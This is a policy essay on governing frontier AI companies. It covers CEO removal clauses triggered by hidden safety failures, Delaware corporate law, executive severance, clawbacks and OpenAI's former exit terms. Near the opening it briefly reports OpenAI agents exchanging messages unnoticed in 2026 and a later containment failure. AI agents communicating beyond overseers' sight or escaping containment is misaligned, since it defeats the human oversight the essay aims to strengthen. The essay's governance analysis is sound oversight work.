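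A company could extend the committee's power beyond releases by requiring its approval before the company starts a very large training run, gives a High model wide access to internal systems, or resumes testing after a containment failure. The third requirement would have applied to OpenAI in July 2026 if staff had recognised and reported the failure. These approvals would slow research, and the committee would have to make far more decisions than if it reviewed only releases. Part-time directors could not make those decisions well without technical staff who report to them.

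## How a safety-triggered removal clause could be written

If a chief executive hides a containment failure, a release veto still leaves them in charge of reporting the next one. A removal clause with a safety trigger could end their appointment. The public record contains no such clause for the leader of a frontier AI company, so any wording has to be new.

### The parts of a clause

A drafter has to settle what event counts, who decides that it has happened, what follows, how long the leader has to correct a mistake, and who can review the decision. An invented clause that covers all of these:

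> *(a) The Chief Executive shall report every Containment Failure to the Safety Committee within 72 hours of learning of it.*
>
> *(b) If the Committee or any two Directors allege in writing that a report is missing or false, the Review Panel shall investigate and decide within 45 days.*
>
> *(c) A late or mistaken report is not a breach if the Chief Executive did not intend it and corrects it within five days of discovering the error.*
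>
> *(d) During the investigation, the Deputy holds the Chief Executive's authority over the testing, use and release of models.*
>
> *(e) If four of the Panel's five members find that the Chief Executive knowingly withheld or falsified a report, the Chief Executive's appointment ends.*
>
> *(f) The Chief Executive may appeal to an arbitrator within 14 days, but does not return to office unless the appeal succeeds.*

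Drafters could reasonably make a different choice in each part. In (a), the 72 hours start when the chief executive learns of the failure. This is fair to the chief executive, but it also gives them a reason to stay uninformed. OpenAI's staff noticed in May 2026 that its agents were exchanging messages, but they did not understand what this meant, so the 72 hours would probably not have started. A stricter clause would start them when any senior manager learns of the failure.

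The correction period in (c) suits mistakes such as a forgotten test or a wrong figure. It should not cover deliberate lies, because a chief executive could then lie and avoid removal by confessing when caught. The company should also delay releasing the model until the correction is complete. Otherwise, management could release it first and finish the tests afterwards.

Under (d), the chief executive keeps running sales, hiring and everything else unrelated to models, which alarms staff and investors much less than a full suspension. But the deputy normally works for the chief executive, so the clause should also stop the chief executive from dismissing the deputy during the investigation.

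The consequence in (e) could be milder. At OpenAI, an adverse finding could lower the reported two-thirds vote required for dismissal to a simple majority. This would keep the protection for ordinary disputes and reduce it for a leader who had lied about safety. An adverse finding could also affect severance and let the company recover past pay, but those terms belong in the employment contract.

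The obvious compromise is for an interim successor to serve during the appeal in (f). Keeping the chief executive in office until the appeal ended would leave the company with a leader whom its own panel had found dishonest, but if the company appointed a permanent successor at once, winning the appeal would do the chief executive little good.

### Which events make good triggers

The invented clause makes concealment the trigger for removal. Drafters could also choose a release that breaks the company's own safety framework, a serious incident, or a regulator's finding.

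| Event | Can others observe it? | How management could game it | Effect on honest reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release against the company's framework | Mostly, since a release has a date and tests leave records | Loosen the framework first, or rate the model below the threshold | Discourages staff from rating a model as dangerous |
| Concealment from the board | Poorly, unless reports have deadlines and signatures | Avoid learning things, or bury them in long reports | Encourages it |
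| Serious incident | Often if it harms outsiders, rarely if it stays inside the company | Dispute how serious it was or what caused it | Discourages it |
| Regulator's finding | Very well, once published | Settle without admitting anything | Makes the company more guarded with the regulator |

If the clause is triggered by a breach of the framework, which looks like the easiest event to prove, a chief executive who controls the framework, as at OpenAI, could avoid triggering the clause by changing the framework. A drafter can prevent this by tying the clause to the framework as it stood on a stated date, and counting later changes only if the guardian agrees to them. The framework also has to be specific. In 2026, OpenAI's rule for Critical models did not list the safeguards it required, so a panel asked whether the company had followed the rule would have had very little to compare its conduct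 with.

An incident is a poor ground for removal because it can happen without the leader doing anything wrong, and because others often can't know about it until the company finds and reports it. A clause can reduce the temptation to hide incidents by stating that an incident reported on time may start a review but can never justify removal by itself.

Concealment is the strongest ground for removal and the hardest to prove. Fixed reporting deadlines make it easier to prove, since a panel can at least see that a report is missing. A signed quarterly statement that the chief executive has disclosed every known failure also helps. The clause also needs to cover lies told to people other than directors. A clause limited to reports to the board would not have covered the false statement about legal clearance that Mira Murati said Sam Altman made to her.

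Using a regulator's finding as the trigger avoids most arguments about what happened, but the finding may come years late, and only where a law gives some regulator the job of making it. A finding works better as an additional trigger than as the only one.

### The AGI clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

OpenAI and Microsoft's partnership agreement once included a trigger that affected money and technology, not anyone's job. The triggering event was vaguely defined, and one of the parties decided whether it had happened. A removal clause would share both problems.

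When Microsoft first invested in 2019, OpenAI insisted that it would regain exclusive rights to its technology once it achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI), according to Reuters' *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract*. OpenAI's charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Reuters points out that this definition leaves unclear which humans count, how to measure the economic value of many jobs, and whether anyone can test the claim before putting the system to work.

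A later agreement apparently replaced the charter's definition of AGI with a financial test. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, quotes a December 2024 press report that AGI would be reached once OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. This test had little to do with what most people mean by AGI. It was easier to measure than the charter's definition, but someone would still have to predict whether the systems could generate that much profit.

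OpenAI alone could decide that it had reached AGI, and Microsoft reportedly worried that it would do so too early, according to Fortune (2025). In October 2025 the companies agreed that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration. They also reduced the consequences of a declaration. Microsoft (2025) announced that it would keep its rights to models and products through 2032 whether or not OpenAI reached AGI. Verification would still end OpenAI's revenue-sharing payments. It would also end Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods, which would otherwise last through 2030.

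The panel could only check a declaration that OpenAI chose to make, which was tolerable because OpenAI stood to gain from making one. A chief executive stands to lose from a removal clause and would never declare the event that triggers it, so someone else must be able to start the process. In the invented clause, any two directors can.

In April 2026 the companies removed the remaining link by agreeing that payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress", up to a total cap, according to Microsoft (2026). Willison and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* both conclude that the AGI clause is gone. There is no public sign that the panel ever ruled on anything. Altman said on a podcast in late 2025 that "we built AGI", but apparently neither company treated this as a declaration.

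Other industries have moved towards triggers that are easier to check. Reuters describes catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose money if a disaster such as a hurricane strikes. After a 2008 hurricane, a reinsurer and its bondholders fought for five years over what one agreement covered. Newer bonds often depend on a measurement such as the wind speed at a named place. This kind of trigger can miss real damage, because a storm can wreck a city without producing high winds at the place where they are measured. A missed reporting deadline has the same weakness as a trigger for removal, since a company can meet every deadline and still be dangerous, but people will rarely disagree about whether a deadline was missed.

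The parties to the AGI clause also dropped it as soon as both preferred certainty. A company and its chief executive could agree to delete a removal clause just as easily. For the clause to survive, its deletion must require the consent of someone who wants it kept, such as the guardian, and perhaps advance notice to an attorney general, as OpenAI's memorandum requires for other changes.

### Why most alarms would be false

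Serious failures are presumably rare, so even a fairly accurate trigger will fire mostly by mistake. Suppose that a company has a serious safety failure in 2 per cent of quarters. Its trigger catches 90 per cent of these failures and fires falsely in 5 per cent of the other quarters. (All of these numbers are invented.)

Over 10,000 quarters there would be 200 failures, and the trigger would catch 180 of them. It would also go off in 490 of the 9,800 quarters without a failure. Only 180 of the 670 quarters in which it went off, or about 27 per cent, would therefore include a failure.

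At one company, this means a false alarm about every five years. If quarters are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in ten years is about 87 per cent. A clause that automatically dismissed the chief executive would therefore very probably dismiss someone because of a false alarm within a decade.

If a review panel confirmed 90 per cent of the real firings and 10 per cent of the false ones, it would confirm 162 real firings and 49 false ones, so about 77 per cent of confirmed firings would be real. The panel would also wrongly clear 18 real failures. To reach 77 per cent without a panel, the drafters would have to cut the trigger's false alarms from 5 per cent of quarters to about half of one per cent, which seems unachievable for any trigger that relies on human judgment.

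The result depends heavily on how common failures are:

| Quarters with a serious failure | Share of firings that are real | Share of panel-confirmed firings that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 8% | 45% |
| 2% | 27% | 77% |
| 10% | 67% | 95% |

An alarm is more likely to be false at a safer company. Nobody knows how often real safety problems occur at a frontier developer, and that rate could change quickly as models improve.

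The calculation assumes that the panel finds new information. A panel that reads only the documents that triggered a false alarm will tend to repeat the mistake. If it confirmed half of the false alarms instead of a tenth, only 40 per cent of confirmed alarms would be real. Giving the panel access to engineers and raw test results therefore matters more than appointing famous members.

A failure can be real without being the chief executive's fault. If the chief executive were to blame for half of all real failures, the 77 per cent would fall to 38. The panel therefore has to decide both whether a real failure occurred and whether the chief executive was to blame.

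If wrongly dismissing a good leader does as much harm as wrongly keeping a bad one, removal makes sense when the leader is more than 50 per cent likely to be bad. If keeping the bad leader is three times as harmful, the threshold drops to 25 per cent, and the trigger alone would be barely enough to justify removal. People who expect catastrophe from a careless AI company would set the threshold even lower, and on their assumptions they would be right to remove leaders on weak evidence if the only alternative were to do nothing. But the company can also take away the leader's control of its models for 45 days while a panel investigates. This removes much of the danger and does far less harm than a dismissal, so a belief that the stakes are enormous supports a quick suspension much more than a quick dismissal.

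### How bank regulators remove people

Banking is a useful comparison because regulators there can remove executives for endangering the public, and legislators have had to decide how much proof to require. In the United States, section 1818(e) of title 12 of the United States Code lets a federal banking agency remove a bank's directors, officers and certain others. The agency has to establish three things:

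- misconduct, such as a breach of the law, an unsafe practice or a breach of fiduciary duty;
- an effect, which can be actual or probable loss to the bank, possible harm to depositors, or a benefit to the person;
- culpability, meaning personal dishonesty or a wilful or continuing disregard for the bank's safety.

Probable harm is enough to meet the second requirement, so the agency does not have to wait for a disaster. The third protects an honest banker who was unlucky. A removal clause for an AI company could copy both. A chief executive who skipped a required test could then be removed even if the model turned out to be harmless, but only if the omission was dishonest or reckless.

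The procedure also separates suspension from removal. To remove someone, the agency serves a notice and the person gets a hearing, normally within 30 to 60 days. If the bank or its depositors need protection sooner, the agency can suspend the person immediately, and the person then has ten days to ask a federal court to lift the suspension. The agency has almost no discretion in a narrow set of cases under section 1818(g), which requires it to remove anyone convicted of certain money-laundering offences. In those cases, a criminal court has already established the facts.

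Under Britain's senior managers regime, which has applied to banks since 2016, a regulator must approve anyone before they take a senior post at a bank. Each senior manager has a written statement of responsibilities. The regulator can withdraw approval from a person who is no longer fit and proper, and can penalise a manager if the bank broke a rule in that manager's area and the manager did not take reasonable steps to prevent it. The written statement makes it harder for a manager to argue after a failure that it was someone else's job. An AI company could adopt similar statements without any new law, recording who is responsible for containment, test results and reports to the board.

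A private panel would lack much of what makes these systems work. Bank examiners can demand records, and the bank doesn't choose its regulator. The agencies can also bar a person from the whole industry. A dismissed AI chief executive could start work at a competitor the next day. Microsoft offered Altman a job after his dismissal in 2023.

### When to review and when to remove

An alarm from a test record, an incident or a disputed report should start a review, and should suspend the leader's authority over models if the same thing could happen again during the review. Removal should wait until people independent of the leader have found that the event occurred and that the leader acted dishonestly or recklessly. The leader should be removed without further inquiry only if another body has already made such a finding after a fair hearing, for example in a court judgment that the chief executive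 lied to a regulator about a model's tests.

Drafters still have to choose whether the panel's finding removes the leader directly or goes to the board for a vote. In a vote, directors may be too loyal to the leader to act on the finding. But if the finding removes the leader directly, directors who disagree with the panel will do little to hold the company together afterwards, and the events of 2023 suggest this matters a great deal. A compromise would end the appointment after ten days unless a majority of the non-employee directors votes to keep the leader and publishes its reasons. On a board with eight such directors, keeping the chief executive would take five votes, compared with three under OpenAI's reported rule.

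### Delaware's tools and their limits

Delaware law offers several ways to write such a clause, but most have a weakness. One is a resignation that a director signs in advance and that takes effect on the panel's finding. However, the Delaware Code expressly allows a resignation to be irrevocable only when it is conditioned on the director failing to receive a specified vote for re-election, so a director could probably withdraw a safety resignation when the investigation began. A director who was also an executive would keep that post unless the resignation covered it too.

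The charter or bylaws can set qualifications for directors. An invented example:

> *No person may serve as a Director if the Review Panel has found that the person knowingly falsified a Safety Report.*

Such a rule should at least prevent re-election. It would close a gap at Anthropic, where any four founders could otherwise keep Dario Amodei on the board after the directors had dismissed him as chief executive. The rule is less certain to end a term already under way, because the Delaware Code provides that directors serve until they resign, someone removes them, or a qualified successor takes over, and it doesn't list the loss of a qualification. A drafter could pair the rule with an advance resignation to make it more likely that the term would end.

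For the executive post, the bylaws can set the length of an officer's term, and the statute's wording does not forbid a term that ends on a confirmed finding. Because officers stay in office until their successors take over, the bylaws should name an interim successor. They should also bar reappointment, since a friendly board could otherwise reappoint the same person immediately.

The directors might try to vote in advance to remove the chief executive. Delaware lets them sign a written consent that takes effect on a later event, but only within 60 days, and any director can withdraw before it takes effect. This might be useful around one risky release, but every director has to sign, so a chief executive who sits on the board would have to agree to the removal in advance, which seems unlikely.

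The charter is the most powerful tool. It could let the panel itself suspend or dismiss the chief executive. It can also give directors unequal votes. Suppose that after an adverse finding, each of the four directors chosen by Anthropic's trust had two votes on a motion to dismiss, and the other three directors had one each. Three of the trust's directors would then hold six of the 11 votes, so they could dismiss the chief executive even if the fourth sided with the founders. Under the present rules, all four have to agree. The same three would also make a quorum, because when directors have unequal votes, Delaware law bases the quorum on votes rather than the number of directors.

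Under section 225(c) of Delaware's corporation law, the Court of Chancery, the state's business court, can remove a director as a last resort. The director must first have been convicted of a felony connected with their duties, or a court must have ruled that they were disloyal to the company. The company, or a stockholder suing on its behalf, must then bring another case and show that the director acted in bad faith and that removal is necessary to avoid irreparable harm. This could take years, and the section does not let the court remove someone from the job of chief executive.

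### Putting the clause in a contract: Moelis and section 122(18)

A company might prefer to promise the guardian by contract that it will suspend or dismiss a leader after an adverse finding, because this avoids a charter amendment and the stockholder vote it requires. Until 2024, it was doubtful whether such a promise would bind a Delaware corporation. The board must manage the corporation unless the charter or the statute provides otherwise, and a contract that took a central decision away from the directors could break that rule.

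The Court of Chancery applied the rule strictly in early 2024 in a case about the investment bank Moelis & Company. The day before the bank listed its shares, it had signed an agreement that required its founder's consent to 18 kinds of action. One was removing the chief executive, according to Today's General Counsel's *Court Overrules Stockholder Agreement*. The founder was the chief executive, so the board needed his permission to dismiss him. The court held that the consent rights left the directors too little room for their own judgment. It also recognised that the same terms would have been valid in the charter, as Cooley's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Moelis, Holding Claims Regarding Stockholder Agreement Are Time-Barred* (2026) explains.

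In May 2024, the same judge decided a similar case, *Wagner v. BRP Group, Inc* (Laster, 2024). BRP Group, an insurance business, had promised not to hire or dismiss its chief executive without the approval of its founder, Lowry Baldwin, whose son held the job. The judge found that this promise broke both the rule about the board's powers and Delaware's separate rules on officers. After the lawsuit began, Baldwin had agreed to approve anything that all eight independent directors supported, which made the promise valid under the first rule but not the second.

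Both agreements protected a chief executive, but the reasoning would apply equally to an agreement that removed one. Delaware's legislature responded with section 122(18) of the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law, Subchapter II. Powers*. The section lets a corporation contract with its stockholders to restrict its own actions, to require the consent of named people or bodies, or to promise that it or others will act in a certain way. It overrides both decisions except in lawsuits filed before August 2024, according to Hogan Lovells' *Wagner v. BRP*.

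The Delaware Supreme Court reversed the Moelis decision in January 2026 only because the stockholder had sued too late, and did not decide whether the terms were valid (Jones Day, *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Moelis*, 2026). The BRP case ended similarly in May 2026, according to *Stockholders Agreement Challenge Ends Like Moelis* (2026). These outcomes matter little for a new agreement, because section 122(18) applies to it.

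The OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's trust both hold stock, so either could sign such a contract. An independent safety institute could sign as a stockholder only if it held a share, but the contract could still make the company's actions depend on the institute's consent. The section requires that the company get something in return, even if only what its board considers sufficient. A term is unenforceable if it contradicts the charter or would be illegal in the charter. Directors who carry out the contract can still be sued for breach of fiduciary duty, as Jenner & Block's *Validity of Stockholder Agreements with Delaware Corporations* warns.

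A later board probably could not refuse to honour the promise solely because it thought the dismissal unwise. Laster reviews decades of cases and concludes that directors have no inherent right to escape a valid contract because they now think it harmful. He relies partly on a case in which a company gave a buyer the right in 2003 to take it over later at a price set by a formula. When the buyer used that right in 2007, the court held that the board had made the important decision in 2003 and now only had to carry it out. A board that agreed to a removal clause would be in a similar position once the panel had ruled, although applying a price formula takes much less judgment than deciding whether someone lied.

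The remedy is the harder problem. Under section 122(18), a company that breaks its promise faces the usual remedies for breach of contract, which often means paying damages. A trust with no financial interest in the company would struggle to show that it had lost any money. The contract should therefore entitle the guardian to a court order enforcing the suspension or dismissal, though a judge might still hesitate to grant one against the board's wishes. A charter clause giving the panel the power to dismiss would largely avoid these problems, because the dismissal would not depend on the board keeping its promise.

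## The executive's own contract: grounds for dismissal, severance and recovery of pay

A panel's finding can end a chief executive's appointment, but the employment contract determines what the company owes them. Under common terms, the company owes a great deal unless it can prove serious misconduct. A board that wants to dismiss a leader over safety may therefore have to either pay tens of millions of dollars or start a legal fight it could lose.

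### Cause and good reason

An executive whom the company dismisses for cause usually leaves with only the salary already earned. Any unvested shares, which the company has promised but the executive must keep working to receive, lapse. An executive dismissed without cause gets severance, often one or more years' salary. Some contracts also hand over the unvested shares at once, which lawyers call accelerated vesting. An invented but fairly ordinary definition:

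> *"Cause" means the Executive's (i) conviction of a felony; (ii) fraud or other wilful misconduct that materially harms the Company; or (iii) wilful failure to perform the Executive's duties, if it continues for 30 days after written notice.*

Many contracts add that an act is not wilful if the executive did it in good faith, believing it served the company. This exception would closely fit a chief executive who released a risky model to keep up with a rival.

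| Conduct | Is it cause under the invented definition? |
|---|---|
| Underestimating a model's dangers | No |
| Releasing a model against the safety staff's advice, with the authority to do so | No |
| Ignoring the board's order to finish a test | Only if the chief executive still refuses after 30 days |
| Lying to the board about a test | Only if the company can prove both intent and material harm |
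| A felony conviction for lying to a regulator | Yes |

The fourth row is the most troubling because, if the board discovers the lie before anything has gone wrong, the chief executive can argue that the company suffered no harm. A company could avoid this problem by adding a ground to the definition, such as knowingly giving the board false information about a model's safety, whether or not harm results.

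Poor judgement is harder to add to the grounds for dismissal without severance, because few executives would accept a contract that let the board call any decision it disliked a mistake and refuse severance. Disney dismissed its president, Michael Ovitz, in 1996 after 14 months, and he left with about $130 million. Stockholders sued, but the Delaware courts found that his conduct had not given Disney cause to dismiss him.

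Contracts often treat a resignation for "good reason" like a dismissal without cause. Good reason usually means that the company has cut the executive's pay, moved the job a long way or substantially reduced the executive's authority. This protects executives from a company that makes the job unbearable so that they quit without severance. The same rule could also defeat the invented clause in which a deputy takes over the chief executive's authority over models during a 45-day investigation. A common good-reason clause gives the company 30 days after the executive's written notice to fix the problem. A chief executive who gave notice on the first day of the investigation could resign on the 31st and claim full severance two weeks before the panel ruled. The contract therefore has to state that a safety suspension is not good reason.

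Executives also receive an indemnity, a promise that the company will cover legal costs and liabilities arising from their work. SpaceX's *Form of Indemnification Agreement* gives the standard justification that a company without such protection would struggle to attract qualified directors and officers. Indemnities often require the company to pay defence costs as they arise, so a company that sued its former chief executive for misleading the board about safety might have to fund both sides until the case ended. A dispute over severance would usually fall outside the indemnity.

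### What studies of these contracts found

Researchers have studied chief executives' contracts mainly at large listed companies, and much of their data is about two decades old. Schwab and Thomas (2006), in *An Empirical Analysis of CEO Employment Contracts*, read 375 of them. The definitions of cause for dismissal centred on crimes and deliberate misconduct. They seldom included incompetence, and presumably would not have covered a safety misjudgement either.

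*Explicit versus Implicit Contracts* (Gillan, Hartzell and Parrino, 2009) found that fewer than half of the chief executives of S&P 500 companies had a comprehensive written employment agreement. But companies without one often pay severance anyway. *Golden Handshakes* (Yermack, 2006) examined 179 chief executives who had left Fortune 500 companies and found that more than half received separation pay, with an average package worth $5.4 million. Boards awarded most of this money at their own discretion.

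Yermack's finding suggests that boards pay departing executives partly to avoid trouble. An executive who takes the money normally signs a release giving up any claims against the company, and often promises not to criticise it. The company avoids a lawsuit without formally deciding what the executive did wrong. This may be a sensible bargain in an ordinary business dispute, but after a safety dispute it could leave the next employer, the regulator and the company's own staff without an account of what happened.

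### Suspending the payout until a review ends

Suppose a chief executive earns $1 million a year and has $50 million in unvested shares. Under the contract, an executive dismissed without cause receives severance of twice salary, and all the shares vest immediately. Dismissal would then cost the company $52 million, or nothing if it has cause.

The board may not know on the day of the dismissal which category applies. A third category would let it dismiss the chief executive and hold back both the severance and the shares until an independent safety review had finished. The company would then pay the full $52 million if the review cleared the chief executive, and nothing if it found dishonesty.

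CBS did something similar when its chief executive, Les Moonves, left in September 2018 after allegations of sexual misconduct. The company set aside $120 million while lawyers investigated. In December the board decided it had cause to dismiss him, partly because he had not cooperated fully with the investigation. He contested the decision, and the dispute ended in 2021 with the company keeping the money. Setting the money aside meant that CBS never had to recover it from him, but settling who would get it took more than two years.

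Suspension changes when the company pays but has little effect on how much it should expect to pay. The company would save more by adding a middle outcome for honest but seriously poor judgement, in which the chief executive keeps the $2 million severance but loses the unvested shares. The probabilities in this table are invented.

| Finding | Chance | Cost under the ordinary contract | Cost with a middle result |
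|---|---|---|---|
| No serious fault | 30% | $52 million | $52 million |
| Honest but seriously poor judgement | 40% | $52 million | $2 million |
| Dishonesty | 30% | $0 | $0 |
| Expected cost | | $36.4 million | $16.4 million |

All of the $20 million difference comes from the middle row. Losing the unvested shares there is less harsh than it looks, because they are payment for years the chief executive will no longer work. But the board would have a $50 million incentive to describe an ordinary quarrel as a safety misjudgement, so people outside the board's control would have to make the finding.

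A chief executive who stays in office during a review stands to lose much less from a false alarm. If the $50 million vests in equal quarterly instalments over four years, each instalment is worth about $3.1 million. A review that lasts 45 days delays one instalment at most, and the company can deliver it as soon as the review clears the chief executive.

A $52 million payout would probably not deter the board of a company worth more than $1 trillion from dismissing its chief executive, since it is about 0.005 per cent of the company's value. The terms may affect the chief executive more than the board. Someone who would collect $52 million if dismissed for recklessness, but nothing after resigning, has little financial reason to fear dismissal and a strong reason not to resign.

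### Clawback, malus and a safety restatement

Severance terms apply when an executive leaves. Clawback lets the company recover pay it has already given, while malus lets it cancel pay it has promised but not yet delivered. Malus is much easier to enforce because the company still has the money.

Under the Securities and Exchange Commission's Rule 10D-1, American stock exchanges have required listed companies to have a clawback policy since 2023. The policy applies when a company has to restate its accounts because of a material error. It covers incentive pay that was based on a financial measure, including the share price, and that executives received in the three financial years before the company had to restate. With few exceptions, the company must recover any amount above what the executives would have earned on the corrected figures. It may not indemnify them against the loss.

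The rule applies whether or not anyone was at fault. Suppose an executive received a $4 million bonus for reaching a profit target, and the corrected profit would have earned only $2.5 million. The executive has to return the $1.5 million difference even if a junior accountant made the error and nobody could have noticed it. This seems fair because the executive gives back only money they would not have received if the accounts had been correct.

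A safety equivalent would need a comparable way to calculate what the executive should have received. There is usually no formula for a chief executive's correct pay when a model turns out to be more dangerous than its developer reported. A contract could instead tie recovery to a formal correction of a safety report, a kind of safety restatement. Suppose a chief executive earned $5 million for releasing a model by June. In September, the company corrects its report and admits that the model needed safeguards that were not ready until November. A correct report would have delayed the release past June, so the company could recover the $5 million without proving that anyone had lied.

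The comparison with accounts fails on one point, because an outside auditor can refuse to approve false accounts, whereas an AI company's managers generally decide whether to correct a safety report. Under this rule, a correction would cost them money. A drafter could give the decision to outside assessors. The contract could also limit the no-fault recovery to the bonus for the release, and impose a much larger loss on anyone who knew about the error and hid it.

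McDonald's dismissed its chief executive, Steve Easterbrook, without cause in 2019 over a relationship with an employee, and let him keep a large exit package. The company later concluded that he had concealed other relationships, and sued him. In 2021 he returned shares and cash worth about $105 million. A board that dismisses a leader before it knows all the facts needs a contract term that lets it reopen the payout if it later finds that the leader concealed misconduct.

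British banking rules introduced from 2015 went further than the American rule. Banks had to be able to cancel or recover senior staff's variable pay after a material failure of risk management, as well as after misbehaviour. The risk-management trigger is close to what a safety clause would need.

### Pay tied to safety in other industries

Companies can also reward safety directly, but the measure they choose may have little to do with the danger they most need to prevent. The drilling contractor Transocean based part of its executives' bonuses on safety statistics. In 2010 its rig Deepwater Horizon exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 people. Transocean nonetheless called 2010 its best year for safety, because its overall incident rates were low, and paid bonuses accordingly. After a public outcry, the executives gave their safety bonuses to a fund for the victims' families.

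The executives' bonus formula counted frequent, mostly minor accidents and gave too little weight to a single disaster. An AI company that paid its leaders for a low number of reported incidents would risk the same result and would also reward them for not finding incidents. It would do better to reward completed tests, timely reports and problems that staff find before outsiders do.

Boeing made a similar change after a panel blew off an Alaska Airlines aircraft in January 2024. It gave safety and quality measures 60 per cent of the weight in the annual bonuses of its commercial aircraft division. A large company can therefore base most of a bonus on safety and quality, but serious accidents are too rare for a few years of results to show whether such bonuses prevent them.

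### What the leaders of AI companies have agreed to

Anthropic signed severance agreements with its top executives in October 2026, shortly before its shares began trading. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic CEO's $18 Million Pay Was Mostly Stock And Options*, Dario and Daniela Amodei can each receive up to 24 months' salary "in specified termination circumstances", and the finance chief, Krishna Rao, can receive up to 12 months'. All three would also receive some health coverage payments and accelerated vesting of time-based equity. The specified circumstances are probably dismissal without cause and resignation for good reason, as is usual.

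Each Amodei earns a salary of $1.38 million, so 24 months' pay comes to about $2.8 million. Their unvested stock is worth far more. Financial Express reports that at the end of 2025 each held 1,717,000 unvested stock units, worth about $30.3 million at the time. One twelfth was due to vest in February 2026, with more each quarter, as long as the company completed its listing. If the instalments are equal, each still had about 1.14 million unvested units at the end of November, worth around $95 million at the offering price of about $83. That excludes further awards both received in 2026.

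If the severance agreement accelerates all of these units, at least $95 million depends on the definition of cause. That is small beside Dario Amodei's existing stake of about 3.2 per cent of the Class A stock, which is worth tens of billions of dollars and which he would keep after a dismissal for cause. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei made US$18 million in 2025* reports that the founders have also promised to give 80 per cent of their Anthropic equity to charity. If the promise covers the unvested units, charity would lose about $76 million of the $95 million and Amodei himself would lose $19 million. The harm a scandal would do to a founder's reputation and to the value of the shares they already own probably matters more than anything a pay clause could take.

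The federal clawback rule would cover very little of the executive pay that Anthropic has disclosed. It does not cover salary or equity that vests with time. The stock units also required the listing to go ahead, which is not a financial measure, so the rule probably does not cover them either. To recover this pay after a safety failure, Anthropic would have to adopt a wider policy of its own.

According to SpaceX's *S-1/A*, none of its three top executives has an employment or severance agreement that would pay them anything if they were dismissed. Elon Musk's salary in 2025 was $54,080. His main incentives are two awards totalling about 1.3 billion restricted Class B shares, which he can vote before they vest. The larger award vests in full only if SpaceX reaches a market value of $7.5 trillion and establishes a colony of at least one million people on Mars. The other depends on market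 value and on data centres in space.

Under SpaceX's *Class B Restricted Stock Award Agreement* (2026), which governs the larger award, vesting stops when Musk's service ends, with no exception for dismissal without cause. On paper, he would therefore have much more to lose than an executive with accelerated vesting, but the threat of dismissal is weak because he reportedly controls the votes needed to remove him.

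Musk's agreement also limits SpaceX's ability to create a safety clawback for him alone. His shares are subject to any clawback policy SpaceX adopts, provided that the policy "does not discriminate against" him except where the law or a stock exchange requires it. SpaceX could therefore take back his shares after a safety failure, without his separate consent, under a policy that treated all its executives alike. SpaceX would need his written consent to change the agreement itself in a way that hurt him. It planned to adopt a policy that complies with Rule 10D-1, which would not by itself cover a dangerous model.

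Some of the options held by SpaceX's finance chief, Bret Johnsen, vest only when the cost of carrying a ton to orbit falls by 50, 80 and 90 per cent. None of the performance targets that SpaceX disclosed for its top executives concerns AI safety, but a company could tie pay to completed safety tests in much the same way. The quality of a test would be harder to verify than a cost per ton.

OpenAI is a private company and does not have to publish Sam Altman's contract. He told the US Senate in 2023 that he had no equity in OpenAI, and the restructuring of October 2025 did not give him any. The nonprofit's tax filing lists his 2023 pay as about $76,000. A clause cancelling unvested shares would therefore not affect him, and one recovering two years of salary at that rate would take back about $152,000. While he has no shares, he also has less personal financial reason than most chief executives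 to rush a release, though his investments in other companies may complicate that. If OpenAI gives him shares later, it could attach safety conditions to them from the start.

### OpenAI's former exit terms

OpenAI used equity to limit what departing staff could say. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in *Vox* that the company asked them to promise never to criticise it and to keep the promise secret. Anyone who refused to sign could lose equity that had already vested. OpenAI's *General Release*, the form for departing employees, describes the arrangement as a settlement of "any and all claims" connected with their employment.

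Companies often ask for such promises, but they normally offer something extra in return. In January 2026, Olema Pharmaceuticals offered a departing executive severance for signing an agreement by a deadline. It promised earned salary and a 2025 bonus of $324,925 separately. The executive would have lost a new benefit by refusing to sign, whereas an OpenAI employee risked losing pay for work already done.

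Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2024 after losing confidence that it would act responsibly, refused to sign. He said the equity he expected to lose made up about 85 per cent of his family's wealth. People in his position are among the most useful witnesses to a safety problem, because they know the company and no longer depend on their manager, but the terms gave them a reason to stay silent.

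Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that he had not known about the provision, and that he was embarrassed by it. *Vox* then published company documents that contained such terms and bore his signature. Within days OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, and released them from their promise not to criticise the company, except where the promise was mutual. People who had signed because of the threat could not have known that OpenAI would not carry it out.

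A removal clause triggered by concealment depends on staff who are willing to report it. The company should therefore exempt safety reports to the board, the guardian and regulators from every confidentiality and non-disparagement term, and make vested pay unconditional. Since January 2026, California has barred frontier developers from using contracts to stop certain safety staff from reporting catastrophic risks to the authorities or to responsible managers. The law does not clearly protect a former employee who wants to warn the public, so the contract still has to provide that protection.

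## How the terms are negotiated

Almost every term described so far needs somebody else's agreement. A chief executive has to sign the employment contract, stockholders have to vote for a change to the charter, and a charity that wants to reorganise a business it controls may have to satisfy an attorney general. Anyone whose agreement is needed can ask for something in return. How much they get depends on what they can withhold and how soon the others need it.

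| Party | What it usually wants | What it can withhold | When its leverage peaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders | Control that survives the sale of new stock | Their work, their reputation and their votes | Before the first large investment, and again when investors compete for shares |
| Incoming chief executive | Severance and narrow grounds for dismissal | Acceptance of the job | Between the offer and the signature |
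| Incoming directors | Information, an indemnity and a vote that counts | Their name | Before they join |
| Investors | A return, and a way to overrule guardians | Money | Just before a funding round closes |
| Cloud partners | Long purchase commitments and access to models | Computing power, and consent under existing contracts | When chips are scarce or a contract has to change |
| Employees | Shares they can sell, and freedom to speak | Their labour | During a leadership crisis or a share sale |
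| Attorneys general | Protection of a charity's assets and purpose | A promise not to sue | Before a restructuring closes |

A candidate for a board seat can make access to engineers and raw test results a condition of joining. That leverage can disappear once the candidate joins, because if management then refuses access, a director can only complain or resign.

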